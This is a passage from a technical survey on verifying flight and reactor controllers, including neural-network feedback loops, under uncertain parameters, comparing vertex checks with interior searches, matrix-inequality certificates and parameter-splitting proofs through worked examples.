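*Harrier Aircraft Control Law Clearance Analysis Using a Bifurcation-Based Method*, a University of Bristol study by Lowenberg and Jones, reports a worse result for the same Harrier and the same five parameters. The industrial method found no violation at any of the seven speeds, but Lowenberg and Jones's own method found that the stability margin fell below 1 at three of them: to 0.934 at 200 knots, 0.910 at 130 knots and 0.934 at 110 knots. At 130 knots, they could clear the aircraft only for angles of attack from 4° upwards, while the industrial method had cleared it from −0.4°.

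They followed the aircraft's steady flight continuously as the angle of attack changed, which let them examine angles that a grid with steps of 2° could miss. At the angle where the nominal aircraft came closest to a violation, they swept one parameter at a time from its minimum to its maximum. But for the final result they set each selected parameter to its minimum or maximum, so the three violations are not evidence of an interior worst case.

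A rule for combining uncertainties also contributed to the difference. Several aerodynamic parameters are unlikely to be at their extremes together, so the rule narrows their ranges when more of them vary at once. The industrial method varied all three aerodynamic parameters together, with the narrowest ranges. Lowenberg and Jones also varied them one or two at a time, with wider ranges, and almost always found a worse case that way. Such combinations lie outside the box whose corners the industrial method tested.

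The study contains one interior minimum. At 200 knots, with the other four parameters nominal, the margin was smallest when the centre of gravity was at about 0.7 on the scale from −1 to 1. Lowenberg and Jones used the value 1 instead, to keep their results comparable with the industrial method. They note that testing interior values could reveal worse cases, but they expect the improvement to be small and perhaps not worth the extra computation.

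### When the vertices gave the right answer

In a second example, Mannchen, Bates and Postlethwaite tested a landing-approach controller on a detailed model of a Boeing 747. The uncertain parameters were the mass, between 300,000 and 350,000 kg, and the horizontal and vertical position of the centre of gravity. They tested five values of each parameter, giving 125 combinations, of which eight were vertices. The worst of the 125 was a vertex, with the greatest mass and the centre of gravity as high and as far aft as possible. The stability margin there was 0.82, a violation, compared with 1.24 for the nominal aircraft.

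A different search, using the µ lower bound, led to the same vertex. But µ-analysis could guarantee a margin of only 0.31 for the whole box. Mannchen and colleagues consider this value conservative, and it probably is, but the calculation does not exclude an interior case with a margin between 0.31 and 0.82.

### Many interior cases, little change in the verdict

The largest comparison uses HIRM+, a theoretical model of a fighter aircraft. Varga's *Optimisation-Based Clearance* covers eight combinations of speed and altitude, with up to 51 angles of attack for each. The basic analysis had five uncertain parameters for pitching motion and six for rolling and yawing. At each flight condition, an optimiser searched the continuous parameter box for the worst value of a criterion, and Varga compared the result with the values at the vertices. Because the flight conditions stayed on the same grid,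 the comparison isolates the effect of interior parameter values.

The optimiser found many worst cases in the interior of the parameter sets. They were worse than the vertices, but rarely by enough to turn a pass into a fail, so for these small sets the ranges of angle of attack that passed were almost the same as with the vertex check.

Adding parameters made a much larger difference. When Varga raised their number from five to nine for pitching and from six to fifteen for rolling and yawing, the search found many more flight conditions that failed. Testing all the vertices of these larger boxes would have taken too much computation, so nobody knows whether that would have caught the same failures.

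On a 400 MHz computer, one stability-margin analysis with five parameters took 3.6 hours by checking the vertices and 5.5 hours with the optimiser. With nine parameters, the optimiser took 11.9 hours, while checking the vertices would have taken about 58 hours, 16 times as long as with five.

An optimiser can also do worse than a vertex check. One criterion, which predicts whether a pilot's corrections could set off an oscillation, was numerically noisy, and a gradient-based search found less severe cases than the vertex check did. Varga obtained the best results for pitching with a slower search that used no gradients. An engineer who replaces the vertex check with a local search may therefore miss a failure that the vertex check would have found. When there are few parameters, running both avoids this.

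### Current practice

Newer clearance work routinely searches the interior of the parameter set. *Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System* (Weiser, 2025) describes the process that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used for an uncrewed solar aircraft with a 27-metre wingspan. Simulations of a fixed set of scenarios check the controller's functions and its response to gusts and faults. A global optimiser then searches for the worst combination of altitude, airspeed, gust size, gust direction and seven physical parameters. Finally, thousands of random simulations show how likely the aircraft is to violate a requirement.

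The optimiser found violations of three of six limits. The worst load factor was 2.39 g against a limit of 2 g, and the aircraft could also exceed its maximum airspeed or fall below its stall speed. In all three cases most of the physical parameters were well inside their ranges. In the load factor case, pitch damping was 7.5 per cent above its nominal value and yaw damping 4.3 per cent below, although both could vary by 15 per cent.

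These results do not show that a vertex check would have missed the violations, because Weiser did not run one for comparison. Weiser did run 3,000 random simulations for each of the three worst-case parameter sets and for the nominal aircraft, varying the flight condition and the gust. The load factor depended on the gust and the flight condition, and the choice of parameter set had no visible effect on it, so the interior parameter values found for that limit may mean very little. The parameter set did affect overspeed and stall, and only the worst-case sets for those two limits produced violations of them. None of the 12,000 simulations was as severe as the worst cases from the optimiser, so random sampling alone would have understated them.

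### Reactors controlled with extreme scenarios

In chemical engineering, some controllers use extreme parameter values in their calculations. A model predictive controller simulates the plant several steps ahead, chooses the inputs with the best predicted result, applies the first of them and repeats the calculation when new measurements arrive. A multi-stage controller arranges these predictions in a tree, with a branch for each parameter combination it considers. According to *Robust Multi-Stage Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Using Sigma Points* (2020), these are usually all the combinations of each parameter's minimum, nominal and maximum values. Two parameters then give nine branches at each branching point, or 81 scenarios if the tree branches twice.

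For a nonlinear plant, the controller guarantees that the constraints hold only for the parameter values in the scenario tree. In *Multi-stage Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with verified robust constraint satisfaction*, Lucia, Paulen and Engell (2014) describe this as one of the method's problems. They calculate rigorous bounds on the states over the whole parameter set, and repeatedly update the controller's optimisation problem until those bounds satisfy the constraints. In simulations of an industrial polymerisation reactor, this procedure was fast enough to run in real time.

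The simpler design, which uses extreme and nominal parameter values, has a good record in simulation. Subramanian, Abdelsalam and colleagues (2022) recommend it as a rule of thumb in *On the Practical Design of Tube-enhanced Multi-stage Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. They cite work from 2014 on industrially relevant case studies in which controllers designed this way satisfied the constraints for all parameter values, even though the plants were nonlinear. They add that the method often works when the scenario tree branches only once, although this is not guaranteed in advance.

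The chemistry is one reason extreme parameter values can work well. *Robust Multi-Stage Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Using Sigma Points* simulates a small reactor that must stay between 322 and 326 kelvin, with an uncertain reaction rate and an uncertain heat of reaction. The reaction releases heat at a rate proportional to the product of the two. In a given reactor state, this rate is therefore affine in each parameter separately, so its largest and smallest values over the box occur at vertices. In the controller's predictions, the scenarios with the least heat reached the lower temperature limit and those with the most heat reached the upper one.

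This reasoning covers only one instant. A slow reaction leaves more unreacted material in the vessel, which can release its heat later, so the parameter values that produce the highest temperature at the end of a run need not be at a vertex. Frequent measurements help because the controller corrects its plan at every step.

The same paper reports tests of its controllers on 100 random parameter combinations for the small reactor and another 100 for an industrial polymerisation reactor. Most of these combinations were not in the controllers' trees, so they could have been a useful test of the interior. But for these runs it reports the amount of product and the batch length, not whether any run broke a temperature limit. The individual runs it describes in detail use the nominal parameters, which the standard tree already includes.

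The paper's main objection is that the standard tree is too cautious. Parameters estimated from data often lie in an ellipse, and the corners of the surrounding box are combinations that the data make implausible. For the polymerisation reactor, a controller given the exact parameters finished a batch in 1.4 hours, while the standard multi-stage controller took 3.2 hours. Replacing the corners with points that fit the ellipse reduced this to between 2.4 and 2.6 hours.

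Because these new points do not automatically cover the rest of the ellipse, the controller calculates the spread of the predicted outcomes and multiplies it by a safety factor. For the small reactor, a global optimisation over the whole parameter set gave a factor of about 1.57. For the polymerisation reactor, the factor of 1.75 came from trial simulations, so its coverage of the interior depends on how thorough they were.

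### What is missing for neural controllers

None of the aircraft or reactors above had a neural controller. The evidence against separate vertex checks for neural feedback loops therefore consists of these non-neural studies and constructed examples, such as the single-neuron loop that is safe at b = 0.5 and b = 1.5 but not at b = 1. It does not include a parameter sweep in which a trained neural controller passed at both ends of the range and failed in the middle. Niloy and colleagues did not find such a failure in their search either, since all their simulated trajectories converged.

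The non-neural studies cannot show how often trained networks fail in this way. The interior worst cases on the Harrier and HIRM+ arose with conventional controllers, and such cases could be more or less common with a network. Researchers could investigate this by repeating Varga's comparison with a trained network, testing every vertex plant and then searching the interior with the same initial states and safety criterion. Publishing the worst value from each search would also show whether the difference was large enough to change whether the system met the criterion.

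## Which vertex conditions remain valid for neural loops?

Checking the vertices of the parameter polytope is still enough when the check covers a single step from every state instead of a complete run. If the plant is affine in θ and the network reads only the state, a certificate shared by all the vertices covers the whole family, as in a linear loop. A convex set that is invariant for every vertex plant is invariant for the whole family, and a convex Lyapunov function that decreases for every vertex plant decreases for the whole family.

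In both cases, the proof must cover all of the infinitely many states in the region. Covering them is most of the work in verifying a neural loop.

### Six evaluations for one neuron

The one-neuron loop that passed the separate vertex check but violated its limit at b = 1 was

x(k+1) = x(k) + b·(1 − 4·ReLU(x(k) − 1)), with b between 0.5 and 1.5.

The loop has an invariant interval, [−5, 2.5]. The network has a kink at x = 1, and on each side of it the next state is affine in x when b is fixed and affine in b when x is fixed. The extremes of the next state over a rectangle of x and b values on one side of the kink are therefore at the corners. The two rectangles, one on each side, have six distinct corners in total.

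| x | Control input | Next state, b = 0.5 | Next state, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | −5 | 0 | −5 |

All six next states lie in [−5, 2.5], so for every plant in the family, a state that starts in this interval stays in it. In particular, a run that starts at 0 never exceeds 2.5.

The test needs the row for the kink. The interval [−4, 2] passes at its two ends, where the next states are −3.5 and −2.5 from x = −4, and 0.5 and −2.5 from x = 2. But from the kink at x = 1, the plant with b = 1.5 moves to 2.5, which is outside the interval.

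The vertex plants must also share the same invariant set. With b = 0.5 the interval [0, 1.5] is invariant, and with b = 1.5 the loop alternates between 0 and 1.5, so the set {0, 1.5} is invariant. Both sets are within the limit of 1.6, but the plant with b = 1 exceeds it when it reaches 2.

The shared interval holds even if b changes at every step, because the test does not require b to be constant. The bound is therefore loose over short runs with constant b, where the largest position in the first two steps is 2 rather than 2.5. If b is 1 in the first step and 1.5 in the second, the loop reaches 2.5. Over longer runs, plants with constant b also come close to the bound. The plant with b ≈ 1.309 reaches 2.31 at the third step, and the one with b ≈ 1.479 reaches 2.48 at the sixth.

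### Larger networks, region by region

The same method works for any ReLU network if the engineer can list its linear regions. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) applies it to linear plants in continuous time. By Nagumo's theorem, a set is invariant exactly when the velocity at every boundary point is directed inwards or along the boundary. On the part of a polytope's face that lies in one linear region of the network, the velocity is affine in the state, so its outward component is largest at a corner of that part. The program therefore tests only these corners and skips linear regions that do not touch the boundary.

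Their plant has known parameters, but the test extends easily to a polytope of plants. At a fixed corner, the velocity is affine in θ, so it is enough to test each corner with each vertex plant. An engineer could run the program separately for each vertex plant, provided every run tests the same set. That set is invariant for the whole family if and only if it is invariant for every vertex plant. The linear regions depend only on the network, so the program has to find them only once.

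In continuous time, the safe set may also have holes. Jouret and colleagues remove polytopic obstacles from it and require that the velocity on an obstacle's boundary never point into the obstacle. This condition is also affine in θ, so checking the vertices suffices even though the safe set is not convex. In the earlier example, an unknown crosswind carried a vehicle past a post on either side. If the vehicle moves forward at constant speed, its velocity on the near face of the post points into the post whatever the wind, so both vertex plants fail this test. Both passed the separate vertex check because neither hit the post from its particular starting point.

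The computation time depends mainly on the number of regions and the number of states. For a robot moving in a plane, increasing the network from 32 to 512 hidden neurons raised the number of regions from 125 to 1,835 and the time from 28 seconds to 76 minutes on a 2016 laptop. For a chain of carts joined by springs and dampers, with the network fixed at 16 hidden neurons, going from two states to eight raised the number of regions from 37 to 8,120 and the time from 6 seconds to 27 minutes. The method requires piecewise affine activations, so a tanh network would need a different one.

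Testing corners in the state space proves that a polytope is invariant, but not that a quadratic Lyapunov function V decreases. On one linear region, V at the next state is convex in x, but the decrease condition also subtracts V(x), and the difference can peak between the corners. For example, with V = x² and the map from x to 0.5x + 0.2, V falls by 0.91 at the corner x = −1 and by 0.51 at the corner x = 1, but rises by 0.04 at x = 0.

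### Replacing the neurons with inequalities

To prove a decrease for all states at once, engineers often replace each neuron with an inequality that its input and output always satisfy. For |v| ≤ 1, the output w = tanh(v) lies between 0.76v and v. Whatever the sign of v, this means that

(w − 0.76v)(v − w) ≥ 0.

This is a sector bound, the simplest kind of quadratic constraint. Tanh no longer appears in it, so anything proved from it holds for every function in the same sector.

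A small loop shows how the bound combines with the vertices. Let x(k+1) = x(k) − b·tanh(x(k)), with b between 0.5 and 1.5, and take V = x². Write w for tanh(x). To show that V decreases for |x| ≤ 1, add four times the sector expression to the change in V:

(x − bw)² − x² + 4(w − 0.76x)(x − w).

The added term is never negative for the real network, so if the sum is negative, the change in V is too. At b = 0.5 the sum is −3.04x² + 6.04xw − 3.75w², and at b = 1.5 it is −3.04x² + 4.04xw − 1.75w². Both are negative unless x = w = 0. With x and w fixed, the sum is convex in b, so it is also negative for every b between 0.5 and 1.5. The state of every plant in the family therefore converges to 0 from any start with |x| ≤ 1 and never leaves the range where the sector bound is valid.

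Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, extend this to full networks and to linear plants x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) in which every entry of A and B has its own interval. Let z be the list of all state variables and all neuron outputs. The control input is linear in z once it is measured from the equilibrium, so the next state is Fz, where F is affine in A and B. Each neuron contributes a sector expression with its own non-negative weight, and X denotes the matrix of their weighted sum. With V = xᵀPx, the condition is

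(Fz)ᵀP(Fz) − xᵀPx + zᵀXz < 0 for every z other than zero.

F appears twice in the first term, as A did in the discrete-time test for linear loops, and the Schur complement again removes the product:

[[X − E, FᵀP], [PF, −P]] ≺ 0, where zᵀEz = xᵀPx.

The inequality is now affine in A and B, so if it holds at every vertex with the same P, averaging extends it to the whole family. Zhang and Xu also use the same neuron weights at every vertex, although averaging would also work with different weights at each vertex because X is affine in them. A convex solver can find the unknowns, which are P and the weights.

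A further inequality keeps the certified region, the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1, inside the range where the sector bounds hold. Every trajectory that starts in this ellipsoid converges to the equilibrium for every plant in the family.

With n states and m inputs, there are n(n + m) entries and up to 2^(n(n+m)) vertices. Four states and two inputs already give 16,777,216 if every entry is uncertain. Zhang and Xu therefore offer three relaxations that avoid the vertices. In the matrix inequality, an entry that deviates from its central value by f adds a term of the form 2fpq, where p and q depend on the state and neuron outputs but not on f. If |f| is at most r, then for any positive γ,

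2fpq ≤ γr²q² + p²/γ.

The right-hand side does not contain f, so one larger inequality covers every value of every entry. The drawback is that the separate worst cases may not be able to occur together. Zhang and Xu prove that all three relaxations succeed on the same problems, so the engineer can use the smallest. For a chain of four carts with 32 neurons, the smallest has 124 unknowns, compared with 452 and 1,628 for the other two.

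### A pendulum and a chain of carts

Zhang and Xu first test the method on a linearised upright pendulum with a length between 0.49 and 0.51 metres. Its controller is a tanh network with two layers of 32 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning. The vertex inequalities took 2.99 seconds to solve and certified a region with an area of 1.561. The relaxations certified an area of 1.560, and the smallest relaxation took 0.54 seconds to solve. Simulated runs from random points on the region's boundary all converged.

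This is a fairly mild test. The length is uncertain by only 2 per cent, and the certified region covers about 2.6 per cent of the range of angles and speeds that the model allows. In that region, the inputs to the first layer stay between −0.1 and 0.1, where tanh(v) is between 0.997v and v, so the layer is almost linear. The certified region shrinks as the uncertainty in the length grows. The length affects three entries of the pendulum's matrices. Treating them as independent adds corners that match no real pendulum, but with so little uncertainty these corners did not prevent a proof.

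The second test uses the chain of carts from Jouret and colleagues, with stiffness and damping uncertain by 5 per cent. A tanh network imitates a model predictive controller. The table compares the vertex inequalities with the fastest relaxation. Volumes are comparable only within a row, because the number of dimensions differs between rows.

| Carts | States | Time, vertices | Time, relaxation | Volume, vertices | Volume, relaxation |
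|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.103 s | 0.098 s | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.153 s | 0.142 s | 288.9 | 288.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 673.4 s | 0.169 s | 2,051 | 2,036 |
| 4 | 8 | over 3 hours | 0.320 s | unknown | 22,473 |

The relaxation lost less than 1 per cent of the volume wherever both calculations finished, and for three carts it was about 4,000 times faster.

There are so many vertices partly because every matrix entry gets its own interval. Four carts have four unknown stiffnesses and four unknown dampings, so the physical parameter box has 256 vertices. In a simple Euler discretisation, these eight parameters affect 20 entries of A, and 20 independent intervals give 1,048,576 vertices. Since A is affine in the eight parameters, the averaging proof works just as well with the 256 vertices of the physical box. An engineer who knows how the entries depend on each other should therefore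 try the physical parameters first.

Quadratic constraints can describe the plant's uncertainty as well as the network, which removes the need for vertices. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) uses them for time delays and unmodelled dynamics, which a parameter polytope cannot express. The paper bounds how far the loop's output can deviate from that of a trusted reference model.

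### The equilibrium has to stay in place

Zhang and Xu assume that π(0) = 0, which keeps the equilibrium at the origin for every A and B in the family. A shared Lyapunov function V requires some assumption of this kind, because if V proves that every plant converges to the same state, that state must be an equilibrium of every plant.

A set can be invariant for every parameter value even if the equilibrium moves. An example is the three-neuron loop x(k+1) = x(k) + π(x(k)) + θ, where π has slope −3 for |x| below 0.4 and slope −0.5 elsewhere, and θ lies between −2 and 2. Its equilibrium moves with θ and is often unstable, but [−2.8, 2.8] is invariant for every θ in that range. Proving this takes eight evaluations, which pair each of θ = ±2 with the ends of the interval, x = ±2.8, and the kinks in π, x = ±0.4.

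| x | x + π(x) | Next state, θ = −2 | Next state, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.8 | −0.4 | −2.4 | 1.6 |
| −0.4 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | −0.8 | −2.8 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 2.4 |

This proves that the state stays bounded for every θ. It does not prove convergence, and for many values of θ the loop oscillates permanently. If the requirement is only a limit on position, this proof may be enough.

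### A bound on the network's strength

In *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, Talukder and Kumar use the vertices only in the first step of their method. Their plant is nonlinear and continuous-time, and its parameters may change while it runs. They linearise it at the equilibrium, use a solver with guaranteed bounds to find the smallest and largest value of each uncertain matrix entry, and form every combination of those values. The resulting polytope contains all the linearised plants and usually some that cannot occur. Solving matrix inequalities at its vertices then gives a linear controller K and a first quadratic Lyapunov function.

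The final certificate tests no vertices. The controller is K plus a neural network, and the proof uses only a Lipschitz bound L on the network, meaning its output changes by at most L times the change in its input. Similar bounds cover the plant's nonlinearity and the changes in its parameters. The algorithm enlarges L and the region of states in small steps, readjusting K and P each time, until the inequality fails or the region of states reaches the full safe region.

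In their example, two parameters vary by 5 and 10 per cent. Each affects one entry of the linearised plant, so the four vertices describe the linearised family exactly. After 20 steps the algorithm certified every network with L up to 1.1. They then trained a network with five tanh neurons, which had a bound of about 0.82. An engineer could retrain it without repeating the proof as long as the bound stays below 1.1. Zhang and Xu's certificate does not allow this because it covers only one particular network.

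A Lipschitz bound limits how strongly the network responds but ignores the direction of the response. The plant dx/dt = 0.5x + u is unstable without control, and the network u = −tanh(x) stabilises it near zero. But a Lipschitz bound of 1 also admits u = tanh(x), which pushes the state away faster. A certificate based only on the bound therefore cannot verify the first network, so K has to stabilise the plant by itself. The network's benefit in their example was also modest, with the combined controller's median score across 40 simulations 4.92 per cent better than that of a standard linear design.

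### When two corners are enough

The conditions so far concern one step, but monotonicity justifies running complete trajectories at the vertices. Let y be an output that the engineer wants to bound, such as the position after ten steps. Suppose the derivative of y with respect to each parameter has the same sign throughout the box and for all allowed initial states. Then y is largest when every parameter with a positive derivative is at its upper limit and every parameter with a negative derivative is at its lower limit. It is smallest at the opposite corner. With 20 parameters, the engineer therefore checks two vertex plants instead of 1,048,576, although another output may need a different pair.

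The hard part is proving the signs. The derivative of the state with respect to θ obeys its own recursion. If one step of the loop is x(k+1) = F(x(k), θ), then

s(k+1) = (∂F/∂x)·s(k) + ∂F/∂θ, with s(0) = 0.

If no entry of ∂F/∂x or ∂F/∂θ is ever negative, s never becomes negative. The loop x(k+1) = x(k) + b·tanh(1 − x(k)), with x(0) = 0 and b between 0.5 and 1, satisfies this condition. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so ∂F/∂x is at least 1 − b, which is not negative. Since F also maps 1 to 1, the state never exceeds 1, so ∂F/∂b = tanh(1 − x) is not negative. Therefore x(k) rises with b at every step, and simulating the two vertex plants gives the exact range of x(2) for the whole family, about 0.656 to 0.996.

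Strong feedback usually destroys this property. If b can exceed 1 in the same loop, ∂F/∂x becomes negative near the target, because a larger x produces a larger correction. In mechanical systems whose state includes position and speed, a larger position normally means a stronger pull back and so a lower speed, which already gives ∂F/∂x a negative entry. The output may still be monotone in the parameters for a while. For the undamped spring with ω between 2.1π and 2.3π, the position falls as ω rises until the fastest mass has completed half a cycle, at about 0.43 seconds. Until then, the two extreme values of ω give the exact range of positions.

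The engineer has to bound the derivative over the whole box, since it can have the same sign at every vertex and still change sign in between. Interval methods for neural loops already compute similar bounds. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, enclose the network between two linear functions of the state. To find the largest control input over a box of states, they take the upper limit of each state variable with a positive coefficient and the lower limit of each with a negative coefficient. They then bound the velocity on every face of the box. If it never points outwards, the box is invariant for every disturbance within known limits. A constant unknown parameter can be treated as such a disturbance. They demonstrate the approach on a system with eight states.

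### What a failed test means

A loop can fail any of these tests and still be safe. If a set fails the invariance test, some plant in the family can leave it, but the state it moves to may also be safe. For the one-neuron loop, the interval [−4, 2] failed, but the larger interval [−5, 2.5] passed. If the solver finds no P for Zhang and Xu's inequalities, this may be because the sector admits functions unlike the actual network, or because the family is stable but has no shared quadratic function. An output whose derivative changes sign may still stay far below its limit.

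Some true claims cannot be proved with any shared invariant set. In the one-neuron loop, x stays at or below 2.2 for two steps under every constant b, since the exact maximum is 2. But a shared invariant set that contains 0 must also contain 1, which the plant with b = 1 reaches from 0, and therefore 2.5, which the plant with b = 1.5 reaches from 1. A proof of the 2.2 limit has to use the fact that b is the same in both steps.

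## How does splitting the parameter space prove what the vertices cannot?

An engineer can cover the whole family of plants by dividing the parameter polytope into cells and proving the property over each cell, including its interior. This method, called parameter splitting, needs an enclosure of the reachable set that tightens as the cell shrinks. It does not need the plant to be affine in θ, the requirement to be convex, or all plants to share a certificate.

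### The algorithm

The program starts with a list that contains one cell, the whole parameter box, and repeats four steps:

1. Take a cell from the list. For every time step up to the horizon, compute an enclosure of all the states that any plant in the cell can reach from any allowed initial state.
2. If none of these enclosures contains a forbidden state, accept the cell and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, simulate the loop at one point of the cell, such as its midpoint. If the run reaches a forbidden state, stop and report this parameter value as a counterexample.
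4. Otherwise, cut the cell in half across its longest edge and put both halves on the list.

When the list is empty, the property holds for the whole box. If the polytope is not a box, the program can start from a box around it and discard any cell that lies completely outside the polytope.

Balakrishnan, Boyd and Balemi (1991), in *Branch and Bound Algorithm for Computing the Minimum Stability Degree*, call methods like the enclosure pessimistic, because they can return only "yes" or "maybe". Methods that test a finite number of parameter values, such as the simulation, are optimistic and can return only "no" or "maybe", however many values they test. When both return "maybe" for a cell, the program splits it into two smaller ones, on which the enclosure is more likely to return "yes".

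### Why the result is a proof

A cell leaves the list only when the program accepts it or replaces it with two halves that cover it completely. If the list becomes empty, the accepted cells therefore cover the whole box, so the true θ lies in at least one of them. The enclosures for that cell contain every state the real loop can reach and no forbidden state, so the loop is safe.

The argument does not use convexity. For the pendulum with a length between 0.5 and 1 metre, the program can split the range of lengths. Within a short interval of lengths, 1/L and 1/L² each vary only slightly, so an enclosure that treats them as independent contains only values close to those of real pendulums.

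A counterexample is as conclusive as a proof, provided that rounding errors don't invalidate either one. For the enclosures, the program can ensure this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

### When the program stops

As before, let g(θ) measure the worst violation for the parameter θ, so that the loop is safe when g(θ) ≤ 0. For a cell Q, let U(Q) be the worst violation that its enclosures allow. Then g(θ) ≤ U(Q) for every θ in Q, and the program accepts Q when U(Q) ≤ 0. The enclosures tighten if, for every ε > 0, there is a length δ such that

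U(Q) − g(midpoint of Q) ≤ ε for every cell Q whose longest edge is at most δ.

Suppose the property holds with a margin m > 0, so that g(θ) ≤ −m on the whole box, and set ε = m. Every cell of length at most the corresponding δ then has U(Q) ≤ −m + m = 0, so the program accepts it. Repeatedly halving the longest edge makes every cell that short after finitely many splits, and the list becomes empty. If the program always cut the same edge instead, the other edges would keep their original length, and the cells could stay longer than δ.

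If g is continuous, the program also stops when some plant violates the requirement, because all plants close enough to that one violate it too. Once the cell containing that plant is small enough, the cell's midpoint is a counterexample. The program is sure to reach that cell eventually if it always takes the largest cell on the list.

The remaining case is the one in which the worst plant meets the limit exactly. No counterexample exists, but if the enclosures always have some excess, however small, the program never accepts the cell that contains the worst plant and keeps splitting it. In practice, an engineer sets a smallest cell size or a time limit and treats the parameter values in the remaining cells as undecided.

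If the loop can start from many initial states, some of the excess may come from them. Splitting only θ does not remove that part, so the cells must divide the initial states as well. A similar problem arises in backward computations like the one for the ground robot. In *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022) report that splitting only the set of candidate earlier states cannot reduce the error below a certain level. They overcome this by also splitting the target set, from which the computation works backwards.

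### Eleven cells for one neuron

The ReLU loop

x(k+1) = x(k) + b·(1 − 4·ReLU(x(k) − 1)), x(0) = 0, with b between 0.5 and 1.5,

reaches at most 2 in its first two steps, at b = 1. If the limit is 1.6, the algorithm stops at the first cell, because the midpoint of the range is b = 1, a counterexample. With a limit of 2.1 the loop is safe, and the algorithm has to prove it.

The simplest enclosure is interval arithmetic, which replaces each quantity with its range and combines the extremes. Over the whole range of b, the first position x(1) = b lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the control input lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic therefore bounds the second position above by 1.5 + 1.5 · 1 = 3. No plant reaches this bound, because the input is 1 only up to position 1 and has fallen to −1 at position 1.5.

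The table lists every cell the program evaluates. The first position never exceeds 1.5, so only x(2) matters.

| Cell | Upper bound on x(2) | x(2) at the midpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 1.5] | 3 | 2 | split |
| [0.5, 1] | 2 | – | accept |
| [1, 1.5] | 3 | 1.25 | split |
| [1, 1.25] | 2.5 | 1.688 | split |
| [1.25, 1.5] | 1.5 | – | accept |
| [1, 1.125] | 2.25 | 1.859 | split |
| [1.125, 1.25] | 1.875 | – | accept |
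| [1, 1.0625] | 2.125 | 1.934 | split |
| [1.0625, 1.125] | 1.969 | – | accept |
| [1, 1.03125] | 2.0625 | – | accept |
| [1.03125, 1.0625] | 1.992 | – | accept |

Five splits give eleven cells, and the program accepts six of them. Together these six cover the range from 0.5 to 1.5, and their largest bound is 2.0625, so every plant in the family stays below 2.1.

The cells are smallest just above b = 1. On a cell from 1 to 1 + w, interval arithmetic combines the full push at position 1 with the gain 1 + w, so the bound is 2 + 2w. The excess of 2w can't be more than the margin of 0.1, so w can be at most 0.05. A limit of 2.01 would need 17 cells, and a limit of 2.001 would need 23. With a limit of exactly 2, the property still holds, but the program never finishes, because each time it splits the cell that starts at 1, it accepts the right half and has to split the left half again.

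When the property holds, the order in which the program checks the cells does not affect the total work, because every cell has to pass. If there is a counterexample, the program finds it sooner with a good order.

### Corners of smaller cells

If the program only ran the plants at the corners of each cell, splitting would produce a finer grid but no proof. Suppose the limit for the ReLU loop is 1.7 and an engineer cuts the range of b into three equal cells. Their corners are at 0.5, 0.833, 1.167 and 1.5, where x(2) is 1, 1.67, 1.56 and 0. All four plants pass, but the plant with b = 1 reaches 2. More cells would reveal this violation, but the engineer could not tell when there were enough.

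A grid can be part of a proof if the engineer also knows how fast g can change between grid points. In this loop, x(2) changes by at most 6 times the change in b. Every plant in a cell of width w is within w/2 of a corner, so its x(2) can exceed the larger corner value by at most 3w. This bound is an enclosure because it holds for every plant in the cell.

The corners of a cell are also enough when they test a shared certificate for that cell. This gives the engineer a way to handle families that have no certificate valid for every plant, such as the family

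A(λ) = [[−0.1, 1 + 9λ], [−(10 − 9λ), −0.1]] for 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1,

which is stable for every constant λ but not if λ jumps during the run. For a cell with midpoint c, take V = (10 − 9c)x₁² + (1 + 9c)x₂². Then

dV/dt = −0.2V + 198(λ − c)x₁x₂.

For a fixed state, this expression is affine in λ, so if it is negative at both ends of a cell, it is negative throughout. The last term is zero at the cell's midpoint and grows with the cell's width. Bisecting the range until every cell passes gives 72 cells, which are 1/64 wide in most of the range and 1/128 wide near its two ends. The 72 functions prove that every plant with a constant λ is stable, but they do not cover jumps of λ from one cell to another.

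### A parameter as a state that never changes

Many reachability tools accept a set of initial states but have no separate place for an unknown constant. The usual solution is to make the parameter an extra state. For the ReLU loop, the state becomes the pair (x, b), with the additional equation

b(k+1) = b(k).

The position x starts at 0 and b starts anywhere in the cell. Splitting the range of b is the same as splitting the set of initial states, so a tool that can split the initial states can also split the range of b.

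Adding the unknown parameter as a state can make a linear plant nonlinear. In b·π(x), the new state b multiplies the control input, so a tool for linear plants does not apply directly. A constant push θ that is added to the motion keeps the plant linear. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) uses a plant model with known matrices and a disturbance that takes a new value at every step. An engineer could enter an unknown constant wind as that disturbance, but the analysis would then also cover changing winds. Modelling the wind as an extra state lets the analysis hold it constant.

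However, the equation b(k+1) = b(k) does not by itself keep b constant in the computed enclosure. After one step from x = 0, the reachable pairs (x, b) lie on the diagonal x = b. A tool that stores only a range for each state replaces this diagonal with the square around it. The square contains the pair (1, 1.5), which combines the position of the plant b = 1 with the gain of the plant b = 1.5. From there, the next position is 2.5. The range of b has not changed, but the enclosure no longer records which position belongs to which gain, so it effectively lets b change between steps.

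For the ReLU loop, the cost of each lost link is easy to calculate.

| Links that the enclosure keeps | Bound on x(2) for the whole range | Cells needed for the limit 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (interval arithmetic) | 3 | 11 |
| Between the position and the control input | 2.5 | 9 |
| Also between the position and b | 2.25 | 3 |

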